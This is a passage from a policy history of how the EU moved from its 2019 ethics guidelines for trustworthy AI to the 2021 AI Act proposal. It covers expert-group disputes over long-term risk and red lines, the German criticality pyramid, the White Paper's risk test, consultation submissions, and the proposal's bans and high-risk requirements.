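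Other parts of the draft also contained safety ideas, though they weren't labelled as such. The passage on human oversight said that systems should "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser", which is close to the problem of scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The Asilomar principles also had some influence through AI4People, a project whose lead author was the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The draft took its five ethical principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, operate transparently) from AI4People, which had surveyed the Asilomar list among other documents. But the project condensed dozens of principles into five, and none of the five was specifically about planning for catastrophic risk, as Asilomar had advised.

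### CSER's submission

The public had until 1 February 2019 to comment, and more than 500 people and organisations did. CSER's submission, by Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, drew mainly on the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They welcomed the draft, particularly its requirements on robustness and safety. They argued that these two belong on their own in any list, because nobody would call a bridge trustworthy if it were unreliable or dangerous to cross.

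Most of the submission is a list of methods that the group could add to its guidance:

- **Red teaming.** Security experts deliberately attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Avin and Belfield wanted AI developers to do this extensively, above all for critical systems.
- **Monitoring of AI-relevant resources.** Governments already track fissile material and chemical plants. Under certain circumstances, the submission suggested, it might be feasible to monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI.
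- **Whistleblowing measures.** Protection for employees who pass on worrying information could help prevent misuse.
- **Risk assessment before publication.** Researchers in sensitive areas would consider what could happen if a capability became widely available, and decide how much to publish.
- **Secure hardware and controlled access.** Chips could include features that restrict copying or allow audits, and companies could offer a capability as a service without handing over the system behind it.

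These proposals were practical, and some resembled the rules negotiated in 2023. Those rules used training computation to identify the most capable models and required their providers to carry out adversarial testing, a form of red teaming. In early 2019, though, the proposals were suggestions for a voluntary guide, and Avin and Belfield heavily hedged the one on monitoring.

They did not defend section 5.5, the EU's first text on existential risk, although the group had asked for views on it and their centre was founded to study the subject. They commented instead on the requirements and methods, and discussed cybersecurity. They also advised the group to avoid both the "robot apocalypse" story and the opposite story, in which automation makes everyone better off, and suggested describing AI as a "dual-use" technology that can help or harm. It was sensible for an organisation that wanted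 officials to take it seriously to give this advice.

Other people did comment on the passage, but they disagreed. Smuha calls general AI and moral agents the "most blatant example" of a topic that drew contradictory comments in the consultation. The public split in much the same way as the expert group. A large, one-sided response might have given supporters of section 5.5 an argument, but the divided response left the decision to the group's members.

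### How the passage came out

Smuha reports that no point caused as much discussion as the risks from general AI and moral agents, which the group debated until the last hour of its last meeting, in March 2019. Members widely accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed on whether general AI and moral agents could count as such risks.

Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed Metzinger and other members, give the most detailed account of what happened. They report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, who works on the ethics of AI, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. This is plausible, since a group that needs consensus has good reason to give way to people who may leave. But the report depends on what other members told the journalists about a private negotiation, and the article does not quote Floridi or Dignum or give their reasons.

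Both reported opponents were academics with an interest in ethics, which fits Smuha's observation that disagreements about general AI often did not follow stakeholder groups. Metzinger blames industry for much of what went wrong with the guidelines, but the evidence that industry removed the long-term passage is weak. The dispute looks more like the one Bristow and colleagues describe, over how likely uncontrollable AI is.

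Only a footnote remained. It listed strong AI, artificial consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence as examples of long-term risks in the view of some members, and added that many others thought this unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta write that the section disappeared completely, which seems slightly too strong. A footnote about examples of "such" risks only makes sense if the main text still referred to long-term risks in general terms. The group seems to have kept the idea that distant risks deserve attention but dropped the explanation of how one might arise, which was the part a later drafter could have used.

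Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician outside the group, worked with Metzinger on some text towards the end, but none of it got into the final version. Smuha notes that every member signed the guidelines and that none wrote a dissenting opinion. That includes Metzinger and Tallinn. A dissent would not have changed the guidelines, but when officials began to draft the law, the Commission's files would have contained the argument about self-improving AI under the names of appointed experts.

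### The red lines

Metzinger lost a second argument at the same time, over red lines, meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining them. The European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) lists a three-hour session on red lines in November 2018, with the two of them in charge. Klöver and Fanta report that the candidates included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

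Industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed. Pachl attributed its removal to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The final text drops the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" and refers to concerns and tensions. Companies did not all agree, as can be seen from Bergmann's role, but in this dispute, unlike the one over general AI, members named an industry lobbyist as responsible.

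Parts of the draft already stopped short of a ban. On citizen scoring, for example, it asked for a transparent procedure and ideally an opt-out when authorities score people within a limited area of life. The final guidelines still state that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that developers should not go ahead with a system in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledged the second point in his slides, but objected that the guidelines no longer named any specific practice that everyone must avoid.

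He made his wider criticism in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the guidelines were published. In the excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He also thought that "trustworthy AI" was a confused idea, since only people can deserve trust, and that companies were using ethical debate to decorate an investment strategy. Yet he considered the guidelines the best of their kind in the world. He had told the Parliament much the same, and proposed spending 12.5% of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network of universities.

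Metzinger called it "ethics washing" when companies encourage a long ethical debate to delay or prevent binding law. Klöver and Fanta found some support for this. The group had interrupted its work on legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, and Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, benefited from the delay. Smuha answers that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that it never promised to hold back regulation, and that the same experts went on to advise on binding rules. The charge fairly describes what some companies wanted, but the recommendations appeared in June 2019, so the interruption delayed them by months at most.

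The red lines came back almost immediately. The June recommendations opposed mass surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons and the rating of citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. A press digest by the trade body Eurosmart adds that the experts called for policymakers to define red lines and for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The group also asked the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns listed in the guidelines. Although the guidelines were voluntary, being on that list therefore made an ethical concern a candidate for legislation. Social scoring was on the list, and the AI Act now prohibits it.

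The expert group had dropped self-improving AI from its draft by then. Keeping it might not have led to a rule anyway, because officials could ban a scoring scheme but would have struggled in 2019 to ban something that did not exist. They could more easily have met a request for research funding or for regular assessment of AI capabilities.

### Which of the seven requirements serve safety

The final guidelines center on seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The December draft had ten. The group merged eight of them into four pairs and added one on society and the environment. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the seven, and Smuha lists their components. The last column below is a judgment about whose concerns each requirement mainly serves.

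| Requirement | What it covers | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, informed decisions, human control | Both |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability | Safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality of data, access to data | Fairness and rights |
| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations, telling people they are dealing with AI | Fairness and rights |
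| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, involving the people affected | Fairness and rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | Wider public interest |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, redress | Both |

Three of the seven requirements belong mainly to the fairness side and one to the safety side. Even that one covers safety only in the ordinary engineering sense, in which a product withstands attack, gives accurate results and has a fallback when something goes wrong. CSER had wanted robustness and safety to stand on their own, and the group kept them separate from the other requirements but combined them into one.

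The two shared requirements are the most useful to people worried about catastrophic risk. Human oversight can mean that a person approves each decision, monitors the system and can step in, or decides whether to use it at all. All three assume that the person can recognise a mistake, which safety researchers expect to become harder as systems grow more capable. Auditing and reporting of harm would help with any dangerous system. The sixth requirement extends the benefits of AI to future generations, but it covers this together with sustainability, and it is unrelated to loss of control.

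Fairness advocates had more of their vocabulary in the text, but many were unhappy with it. While the guidelines were still a draft, AlgorithmWatch and its Swiss co-signatories rejected their central concept in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (2019). Pachl wanted enforceable law on liability and product safety, and considered a voluntary guide far too little.

Accounts also differ on how much the Commission listened to the group. The European Commission describes the group's work as central to its approach and credits the seven requirements with guiding the legislation that followed. In April 2020, Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had written its White Paper on AI without direct input from the group, whose members had to read about it in the press.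 They concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

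## 2019–2020: Where the risk-based design came from

The European Commission took most of the requirements in its February 2020 White Paper on AI from the expert group's guidelines. The guidelines had no legal mechanisms, so the Commission took these from EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers check goods before selling them. It also cited a German proposal for five levels of risk, with stricter duties at higher levels. Rights groups disliked the design because it started from risks. At least two groups of catastrophic-risk researchers supported it, but told the Commission in June 2020, ten months before it proposed the AI Act, that AI without a fixed use might escape the rules.

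### How the EU checks products

EU law on toys is a simple example of the product-safety model. The law sets essential requirements, for example that toys for very young children must not have small parts a child could choke on, and European standards bodies turn these into measurable tests. The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment, which means checking the toy against the requirements and documenting the result. If the toy passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the toy, which shops anywhere in the EU may then sell. National authorities inspect goods on sale and can order unsafe ones off the market.

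EU lawmakers were familiar with duties that rise with risk long before anyone applied them to AI. EU law sorts medical devices into classes by risk, with sticking plasters near the bottom and pacemakers at the top. A pacemaker manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess whether products comply with the law. A toy manufacturer who follows the recognised standards can do the assessment alone, so the CE mark on a toy is often just the manufacturer's own claim that it complies.

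Product law already covered AI in cars and medical scanners, and it gave companies one set of rules for the whole EU. Common rules mattered because member states had begun to act alone. Denmark had launched a prototype "data ethics seal" and Malta a voluntary certification scheme. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned that separate national systems could split the single market.

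The Commission also listed problems with applying product law to AI. General safety legislation covered products, so AI-based services in health, finance or transport mostly fell outside it, and it was unclear whether software sold on its own counted as a product. The rules concentrated on dangers present at the time of sale, but a machine-learning system can change afterwards through updates or further learning. It was also unclear who was responsible if another company added AI to a product already on the market.

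Product law has another limitation, which the Commission did not list. It takes effect when a company puts something on the market, but safety researchers also worry about what a very capable system might do while its developer is still training or testing it. A laboratory that kept such a system for its own use would not have to submit it for assessment.

### The German criticality pyramid

Germany's federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year to recommend rules for data and algorithms. AlgorithmWatch's *Germany's data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind* describes its 16 members as mostly scholars and data protection officials, with some industry representatives. The federal data protection authority, the BfDI, notes that consumer advocates also took part. In October 2019 the commission proposed regulating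 algorithmic systems by their "criticality", meaning their potential for harm, with five levels drawn as a pyramid. The examples in the table are the ones AlgorithmWatch reported.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the quality rules that apply to any product | Drinks dispenser |
| 2 | Some | Published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, checks after launch | Prices that change with demand |
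| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval before use | Prices tailored to the individual customer |
| 4 | Serious | Also a live connection that lets supervisors monitor the system at all times, and publication of the factors in its calculations | Credit scoring by a company with a near-monopoly |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban | Autonomous weapons |

To place a system on the pyramid, an official would consider how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how many people the system affects and how it affects society as a whole. The commission thought the harm to society could be much greater than the sum of the harms to individuals. Likelihood depends partly on how much of the decision the algorithm makes and whether anyone can reverse the result. The operator's market power can also count, because a customer who gets a wrong credit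 score from one lender among many can go to another, while a wrong score from a company that nearly every bank consults can prevent someone from borrowing at all.

The commission wanted the EU to put this scheme into a new regulation. It also wanted people to have rights regarding algorithmic systems, including a right to an explanation of individual decisions in some cases, and journalists and researchers to have access to information about the systems. Its members evidently considered grading systems by risk compatible with giving people rights.

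Some advocates agreed. In January 2019 the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, published a regulatory proposal by the computer scientists Krafft and Zweig (2019), *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, and in *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019) vzbv asked European legislators for a regulation with a "risk-based regulatory approach". AlgorithmWatch welcomed some of the recommendations but found the method for sorting systems vague. It also feared that a partial ban would let a company keep a harmful system by adding an employee to rubber-stamp its decisions.

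In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), the trade association Bitkom warned of over-regulation and complained that the commission attributed potential harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. This was a weak example, because the commission had put drinks machines on the level that required no special measures.

AlgorithmWatch predicted that the ideas would soon reach the EU, because the incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, had been a German minister and had promised AI legislation. The Commission's White Paper described the five levels, but only as an example of member states calling for action. Its own design had two categories, high-risk and everything else. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on machine learning, later wrote that the EU's legislative proposal was based on the concept of criticality. The German scheme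 probably influenced the EU, although medical device law was another model of graded risk.

### The White Paper's test

The European Commission proposed to limit new duties to high-risk applications, mainly to keep the burden on companies, especially small ones, proportionate. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it was in a sector where significant risks "can be expected to occur", such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and was used in a way that made significant risks likely. Software that books hospital appointments, for example, is in a risky sector, but a fault in it would not normally be serious enough to justify new rules. The law would contain a complete list of these sectors, which officials would review periodically.

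The Commission made exceptions for uses that would be high-risk in any sector. It named recruitment, decisions affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, which picks out people at a distance in public places by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database.

Developers of high-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight. A conformity assessment before sale would check most of these and could include inspection of the algorithm and the data. If the data was unsuitable, the developer might have to retrain the system in the EU. Other applications would remain under existing law, and companies could volunteer for a quality label.

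Suppose a supermarket chain wanted to buy software that ranks job applicants. Retail was not among the Commission's example sectors, so the software would probably fail the sector criterion, but the duties would still apply because the White Paper treated recruitment as always high-risk. The developer would need training data that adequately represented women and ethnic minorities, and would have to tell the supermarket what the ranking was for and how accurate it was. Depending on the kind of oversight the law required, a manager might have to confirm each rejection. An assessor would check the system before it went on sale. The developer would still have to choose between the measures of fairness that Chouldechova had shown to conflict, and the White Paper gave no guidance on which to use.

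A general text model is much harder to classify because it can translate, answer questions and write computer code, and it belongs to no sector. An application built on it is likely to be high-risk if a hospital uses it to summarise patient records for doctors, but not if an advertising agency uses it to write slogans. The Commission could therefore regulate the hospital's application but had no category for the model itself.

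The White Paper proposed that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. This might have helped, since only a model's developer knows what was in the training data. But the duties would apply only to high-risk applications, and the developer might not know that a hospital was using the model. A criminal who used it to write malicious software would not be working in any listed sector. The Commission listed malicious use among the safety risks in a footnote, but its criteria gave officials no way to classify a model as high-risk on that basis.

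The Commission wanted to limit any changes in the law to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". Biased hiring software met that standard in 2020 but loss of control over AI did not, which supports the explanation that lawmakers had nothing concrete to regulate in the second case. The Commission also wrote that developers largely define how AI products behave and that humans set the goals. The expert group's deleted footnote on self-improving AI described a case in which this would no longer be true.

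Other proposed designs might not have closed the gap either. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* proposed a matrix that rates the risk from the system itself separately from the risk of its application. A dating app with an algorithm nobody can interpret scores high on system risk, but it still falls in the green area because users face no physical or financial damage. A text model with no particular application could have fallen there too.

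### Rights or risks

In *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published a few months before the 2021 proposal, Access Now argued against the risk-based design. It said that risk assessment is useful when a company is working out what could go wrong in its own operations, but that people have fundamental rights however small the risk. A company that weighs its product against someone's privacy treats the two as comparable, and it has an interest in finding the risk low.

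Supporters of the risk-based approach often cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as a precedent. Access Now replied that the GDPR gives people rights over their data and uses risk mainly to decide how companies should comply. It pointed out that the EU's data protection authorities had insisted, while lawmakers were negotiating the GDPR, that companies must respect these rights "regardless of the level of the risks".

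Access Now also objected that some uses are wrong whatever safeguards a company adds. Its examples included remote biometric identification and software that guesses a person's gender from their face. Such software systematically misclassifies trans people, but a risk-based law might well ignore it because most people consider it trivial. With 61 other organisations, including EDRi, Access Now called for red lines, the term that industry representatives had pressed the expert group to drop. For all other uses, in every domain, it wanted a human rights impact assessment in which anyone who wanted to develop or deploy a system would have to show that it did not violate rights.

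Part of this criticism does not apply to the White Paper. Lawmakers, not companies, would have drawn up the list of sectors, and the Commission was considering independent assessors. EU law also permits proportionate limits on most rights, including privacy. The Commission noted that data protection law already allowed remote biometric identification in justified cases with adequate safeguards.

Access Now's warning about systems wrongly classed as low-risk is harder to answer. The Commission replied that data protection and discrimination law would still apply to them. But it admitted in the same paper that opaque AI makes breaches of those laws difficult to prove, and it wanted to require detailed records only for high-risk applications. Someone who suffered discrimination from a wrongly classified system might therefore lack the evidence to enforce their legal rights.

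The best argument for the risk-based approach is that regulators can't examine everything. AlgorithmWatch put the number of existing systems in the thousands, and civil society groups told the Commission they worried that authorities lacked resources. A rule that required a full assessment of every system could leave inspectors with less time for police cameras and medical software. A published list also lets a company know in advance whether it has duties, which matters most to small firms without lawyers. Fairness and AI ethics advocates disagreed about the approach, and one of them, vzbv, had asked for a risk-based law.

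Access Now's proposal had an advantage for people worried about catastrophic risk, though neither side seems to have noticed it. Its impact assessment applied in every domain, so it would have covered developers of general text models, which belong to no particular sector. The assessors would have been looking for human rights violations and would probably have paid little attention to loss of control. But the law would have given developers of general systems a duty that later negotiators could have extended.

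### What catastrophic-risk researchers asked for

The Centre for the Governance of AI, Dafoe's group at Oxford, called the two criteria reasonable in *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and made four suggestions for improving the scope of the rules. The submission was a considerable change from the community's earlier reluctance to propose policy.

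The centre's first suggestion concerned the phrase "can be expected to occur". It asked the Commission to define risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, as the EU's existing risk assessment method did. An official who read the phrase literally might leave out catastrophes, which are usually unlikely. Suppose one fault happens every year and costs €10,000, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cost €1 billion. Only the first is expected to occur, but the second costs €100,000 a year on average, ten times as much. The centre's own example was AI in nuclear power plants.

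The centre then discussed systems that work in several sectors or have general capabilities, such as personal assistants. The White Paper was ambiguous about these, and the centre warned that they "might evade regulatory scrutiny" even though they posed more risk than an application used in one sector. In a footnote, it acknowledged that such systems were not necessarily common yet, but gave GPT-3 as one of three signs that AI was becoming more general. OpenAI had described GPT-3, a text model that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples, weeks before. The centre asked the Commission to clarify how it would assess general systems but did not propose a rule for them.

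The remaining two suggestions were to consider harm to the public interest, such as damage to democratic debate, and how many people use a system. The German pyramid already included both, as well as the combination of likelihood and severity. The Commission had described the pyramid in the White Paper but had not adopted these parts of it. The centre's new contribution was the warning about general systems.

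The centre also wanted independent assessment before sale, because it thought self-assessment inadequate for potentially catastrophic risks. It asked for a database of AI incidents and for tests of how systems behave together. Its example of such interaction was the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market.

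Researchers at institutions including Cambridge and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence wrote the other submission, *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2020), which CSER published. Their main recommendation was to keep the framework and "not water it down". They argued that society expects engineers to meet strict requirements before they build a bridge or a power plant, so it makes no sense to demand less of the self-driving car on the bridge or the AI that runs the plant.

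Belfield and colleagues went further than the Oxford centre on general systems. Companies increasingly built products from multi-purpose components supplied by others, and the law could make the company selling the final product solely responsible. Belfield's group called this clearly insufficient, because the component might be the part that needed testing. They wanted suppliers of these components to meet the same requirements, which would have put duties on the developer of the text model in the hospital example. They did not explain in their submission what would happen if a component had no high-risk use.

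They also "strongly" suggested that developers keep records of compute, the computing resources used to build and test a system. They argued that compute drives progress in AI about as much as data and algorithms do, and that the records would help auditors. If a company reports a small amount of computation for a project but has far more available, an auditor can ask what the rest was for. The submission did not suggest using compute to decide which systems the law covers, as the 2023 rules do, but it is still the clearest early request for a measure that later became central.

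Much of the submission would have pleased rights groups. It called for a moratorium on remote biometric identification, the inclusion of policing on the list of high-risk sectors, and no exemption for systems already in use. It opposed self-assessment, citing failures at Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon. Its opening list of concerns included exploitative work, discriminatory hiring and surveillance, with only a passing mention near the end of advanced systems "that are difficult to understand and control". This may reflect the range of its authors' work, or a judgment about what officials would take seriously.

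Neither submission tried to replace the risk-based design. Belfield and colleagues evidently feared that lobbying would weaken it, and if so, it was sensible to defend it. The drawback was that they presented their concerns about general systems as possible improvements to a plan they said was already good.

### How much of this the Commission reported

The consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020. The Commission received 1,215 answers to its online survey and slightly more than 400 position papers (European Commission, *Public consultation on the AI White Paper*, November 2020). Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages describe those who took an interest, not the European public.

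Among respondents, 42% wanted new legislation, 33% thought existing law might have gaps, and only 3% considered it fully sufficient. New legislation had the support of 11% of large companies, compared with 41% of small and medium-sized ones. According to the text, 43% of respondents favoured limiting new duties to high-risk applications and 31% opposed it, but a chart reverses these figures. The text is more likely to be right, since it also reports support from 55% of businesses and 39% of citizens, and an overall figure of 31% would be lower than both.

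The report includes the rights groups' demands for bans, mandatory impact assessments and more attention to the public sector, where people have little power. Among citizens, 55% wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public places, compared with 4% of businesses. The report also includes several ideas from the two research submissions, such as more levels of risk, harm to society as a whole, independent testing centres and a database of incidents, although other people may also have proposed them.

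The report does not mention general-purpose systems, compute or catastrophe. The closest phrase is "a loss of control or choice", which is listed with items such as profiling and manipulation among the extra risks that respondents raised. It therefore probably refers to consumers rather than to humanity losing control of AI.

The survey's design made this likely. It asked people to rate concerns the Commission had already chosen: safety, fundamental rights, discrimination, explainability, compensation and accuracy. Anyone worried about something else had to write it in a comment or a position paper. The summary concentrated on points that many people had made, and two papers were only about half a percent of the total. Remote biometric identification had its own question, so every respondent was asked about it and the Commission could report the result as a percentage.

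Officials may have read more than the summary. The Commission also put the full contributions online, and the people drafting the law could have read either submission. But anyone who relied on the 17-page report would not have learned that general systems were a problem, and the remark about GPT-3 was in the fifth footnote of one paper among more than 400.

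## April 2021: What the EU proposal contained and whose demands it met

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, ten months after its consultation closed. The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) has 85 articles, and most of its duties fall on organisations that make or use AI for purposes on a list. The list covered much of what fairness advocates had complained about since ProPublica's study of COMPAS, including hiring software, decisions on welfare benefits and police risk scores. But advocates had wanted some of these uses banned, and the proposal let companies sell listed systems that met certain requirements. General text models were not on the list, and the Commission could not have added them without a new law.

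### Four levels of risk

In the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which introduces the proposal, officials distinguish between unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), a web page from the same day, counts four levels by separating limited from minimal risk. Four is the more useful count, because the rules differ at each level:

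- Unacceptable risk: Article 5 bans four practices.
- High risk: companies may sell these systems if they meet the requirements and complete an assessment first.
- Limited risk: a chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. Organisations that use software to read emotions or sort people by physical traits must inform the people exposed to it.
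- Minimal risk: everything else, such as a spam filter, has no new duties, though its maker can join a voluntary code of conduct.

A list of high-risk uses replaced the White Paper's sector test, so nobody had to argue about which sector a product belonged to.

Officials had compared five options in their impact assessment: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, duties for high-risk systems only, the same duties plus voluntary codes for other systems, and mandatory requirements for all AI. They chose the fourth, mainly because it kept compliance costs down. The fifth would have covered general text models as well as simple tools such as spam filters. None of the five options classified systems by capability.

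### What Article 5 banned

Two of the bans concern manipulation: one covers subliminal techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit a group's vulnerability due to age or disability. Both apply only if physical or psychological harm is likely, so they might not cover software that tricked pensioners into expensive loans if the damage was purely financial. Officials expected consumer and data protection law to deal with such cases.

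Article 5 also bans social scoring by public authorities if the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original data. A city would break this rule if it used parking fines to score residents' trustworthiness and moved low scorers down the waiting list for housing. The ban covers only public authorities and those acting for them, so it would not apply to a private landlord with a similar scheme.

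The fourth ban barred police from using live face recognition or similar technology to identify people in public places. It had three exceptions: searching for victims of crime, including missing children; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and finding suspects in serious crimes. Police would need permission from a judge or an independent authority, which they could seek afterwards in urgent cases. They could use the exceptions only in countries that had passed a law allowing it. The ban did not cover private security firms or police use of the same software on recorded footage.

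### The eight high-risk areas

The proposal classed an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system was a safety component of a product that already needed an independent check, or was such a product itself, like some medical software. In the second, the system had a use listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas.

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Face recognition at a distance, live or from recordings |
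| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education | Software that decides on admissions or marks exams |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants, monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Eligibility for benefits, credit scoring, dispatching ambulances |
| Law enforcement | Risk scores, lie detectors, crime prediction based on profiling |
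| Migration and borders | Lie detectors, assessing visa and asylum applications |
| Justice | Helping judges research and apply the law |

Of the listed uses, only critical infrastructure mainly concerns physical accidents. Most of the others involve decisions about people who have little power to object, which fairness researchers had been studying. According to the memorandum, officials selected systems "whose risks have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". This rule favoured fairness advocates, who could point to documented harms, before anyone proposed a particular use.

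National governments had also influenced the list. Their leaders had asked for a clear determination of which applications were high-risk, and in October 2020 the Council presidency called for action on the opacity, bias, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour of some AI systems. The presidency wanted these problems addressed so that AI would be compatible with fundamental rights and authorities could enforce existing law, although unpredictability and autonomy may sound like the concerns of safety researchers.

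### What the maker of a high-risk system had to do

Under Article 9, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the software against measures chosen in advance. It would also have to write technical documentation for the authorities (Article 11) and build in automatic logging (Article 12).

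Article 13 would require instructions telling the buyer how accurate the software was and how it performed on the groups of people it would assess. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit had shown why separate figures for each group matter. Article 14 would require the software to be designed so that a person could understand its limits, avoid trusting it out of habit, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people would have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. Article 15 would cover accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks, such as tampering with the training data.

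Article 10, on data, is closest to the fairness community's work. It would require the firm to use training and test data that were relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and to examine the data for possible biases. The firm could process sensitive information that data protection law otherwise restricts where this was strictly necessary for that examination. The exception is useful because a firm needs to record which applicants are Roma to find out whether its software rejects them more often.

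Read literally, however, Article 10 would be impossible to comply with, because no large collection of job applications is free of errors. Accurate data can also reflect discrimination, as arrest records may, and software trained on a perfect record of an employer's preference for men would learn to prefer men too. The article requires the firm to look for bias but, like the White Paper, does not specify a measure of fairness.

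The penalties indicate that officials took the subject seriously. Breaking Article 10 could cost a company up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, the same maximum as for a banned practice. The maximum for breaking the other requirements was €20 million or 4%.

### Self-assessment

For seven of the eight areas, the provider would check its own product, with no outside review required before sale. Under Annex VI, it would confirm that its quality management system meets the rules, compare its technical documentation with the requirements, and verify that it developed the product as documented. It would then sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and register the system in a public EU database. In the hiring example, the firm would choose a measure of bias and decide whether its system had passed.

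Officials gave two reasons for this in the memorandum, that AI was a very innovative sector and that few people had experience auditing it. They planned strong checks after sale, and the Commission would be able to require independent assessment later without a new law. The argument has some force, since a compulsory audit by people who don't know how to do one would achieve little. But the same shortage would affect the national authorities that were supposed to carry out the checks after sale.

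Biometric identification was only a partial exception. Article 43 lets a provider of these systems choose self-assessment if it has followed official standards in full, although officials wrote in the memorandum that the systems would need third-party assessment.

### Who got what

Rights groups had stated their demands most clearly in *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), an open letter to six commissioners dated 12 January. EDRi and 61 other organisations signed it, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the AI Now Institute. The letter listed five uses of AI that the law should ban or restrict, including face recognition in public places and the scoring of defendants. It came after the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had met on 16 December 2020 to discuss the assessment for the AI proposal.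 The board gave a negative opinion, and officials revised the assessment until the board approved it on 21 March. The proposal was therefore still changing when the letter arrived, but officials had probably already settled on the risk-based design.

The evidence on industry is weaker because the industry demands in the table come from the Commission's own summaries of its 2020 consultation. The table also includes the expert group's seven requirements and the two research submissions of June 2020. The "Commission officials" rows list the aims in the White Paper and the memorandum.

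| Who asked | Demand | What the proposal contained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights groups | Ban biometric mass surveillance in public places | Ban on live identification by police, with exceptions | Partly met |
| Rights groups | Ban or suspend automated technology at borders | High-risk; large EU migration databases mostly exempt | Not met |
| Rights groups | Restrict AI that limits access to benefits and services | Ban on social scoring by authorities; benefit decisions high-risk | Partly met |
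| Rights groups | Ban predictive policing | High-risk | Not met |
| Rights groups | Limit risk scores in criminal justice | High-risk requirements | Partly met |
| Rights groups | Involve affected communities in making AI law | Advisory board made up of officials | Not met |
| Industry | Limit new duties to high-risk uses | Only bans and disclosure duties go further | Met |
| Industry | Self-assessment before sale, official checks afterwards | Seven areas, and sometimes the eighth | Met |
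| Industry | Sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision | Included | Met |
| Respondents generally | A narrow definition of AI | Software made with any of a broad list of techniques | Not met |
| Expert group | Human oversight, robustness, data governance, transparency | Binding for high-risk systems | Met |
| Expert group | Fairness and non-discrimination | Bias checks on data; accessibility voluntary | Partly met |
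| Expert group | Accountability | Records and incident reports, but no right of complaint | Partly met |
| Expert group | Social and environmental well-being | Voluntary codes | Not met |
| Researchers | Weigh severity and numbers affected, as well as likelihood | Among the criteria for adding uses | Partly met |
| Researchers | Explain how to assess general systems | Nothing specific | Not met |
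| Researchers | Duties for suppliers of multi-purpose components | None for a component with no high-risk use | Not met |
| Researchers | Records of computation | Required for high-risk systems | Partly met |
| Researchers | Independent assessment before sale | Some biometric systems, and products that already needed it | Partly met |
| Researchers | Treat policing as high-risk | Included in Annex III | Met |
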